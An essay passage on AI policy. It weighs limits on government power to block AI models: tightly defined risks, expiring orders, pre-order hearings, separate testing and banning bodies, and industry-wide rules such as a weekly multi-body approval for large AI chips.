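Bostrom goes further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), arguing that if some discovery let almost anyone easily cause mass destruction, a state might have to watch everybody all the time to prevent it. Controlling a dozen developers now would threaten liberty much less. This is a strong argument for early control if it keeps the dangerous capability from spreading, but published weights and better algorithms make that uncertain.

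### Limits on the power to limit AI

Amodei would let the government block a model only for four named risks and would protect companies against political favouritism. Naming the risks helps only if the law defines them tightly. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports how the Washington court read a law about suppliers who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic says the judges took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which could cover nearly every government contractor. Almost any capable model poses some cyber risk, so an AI law should also say how likely and how severe the harm must be. But officials could not act against an unlisted danger until Congress added it.

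Expiry dates do little if the official who holds a power can also renew it. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Requiring Congress to renew a power is a stronger check, but deadlock could end a useful power. In July 2023 the government's authority to enforce security rules at high-risk chemical plants lapsed after one senator objected to an extension the House had passed by 409 votes to 1. A sensible compromise would be for each order against a company to expire quickly and for the law itself to expire after several years.

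Courts can stop an abuse, but often not before it does damage. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump announced them and took six months to reach a final judgment. A hearing before an order takes effect protects a company better, and here it would probably have exposed the Pentagon's mistake about backdoor access. But according to The Vanguard USA's report of Anthropic's petition, the Washington court called the missing procedure harmless because following it would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Congress could make an order void if officials skipped the hearing, with an exception for emergency orders lasting a few days.

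An agency that both tests models and forbids them can shape its tests to fit a decision it has already made. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon's whole justification was a memorandum of four pages, which one of its own officials wrote after the government had taken two of the three measures the memorandum was supposed to justify. Congress could instead have one body test models and publish its findings, and allow a second body to forbid a model only on the basis of those findings. This would slow decisions, and it would be weak protection if the president could dismiss the heads of both bodies.

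General rules leave less room for favouritism than orders against a single company. If every leading developer had to wait three months before a large training run, no official could use the wait to punish a critic. Buterin suggested a similar principle for chips in January 2025, under which large AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The same approval would cover every such chip in the world, so no government could use the system to switch off only its rivals. But any of the three bodies could refuse to sign, which would stop the chips hospitals use as well as those of a reckless developer.
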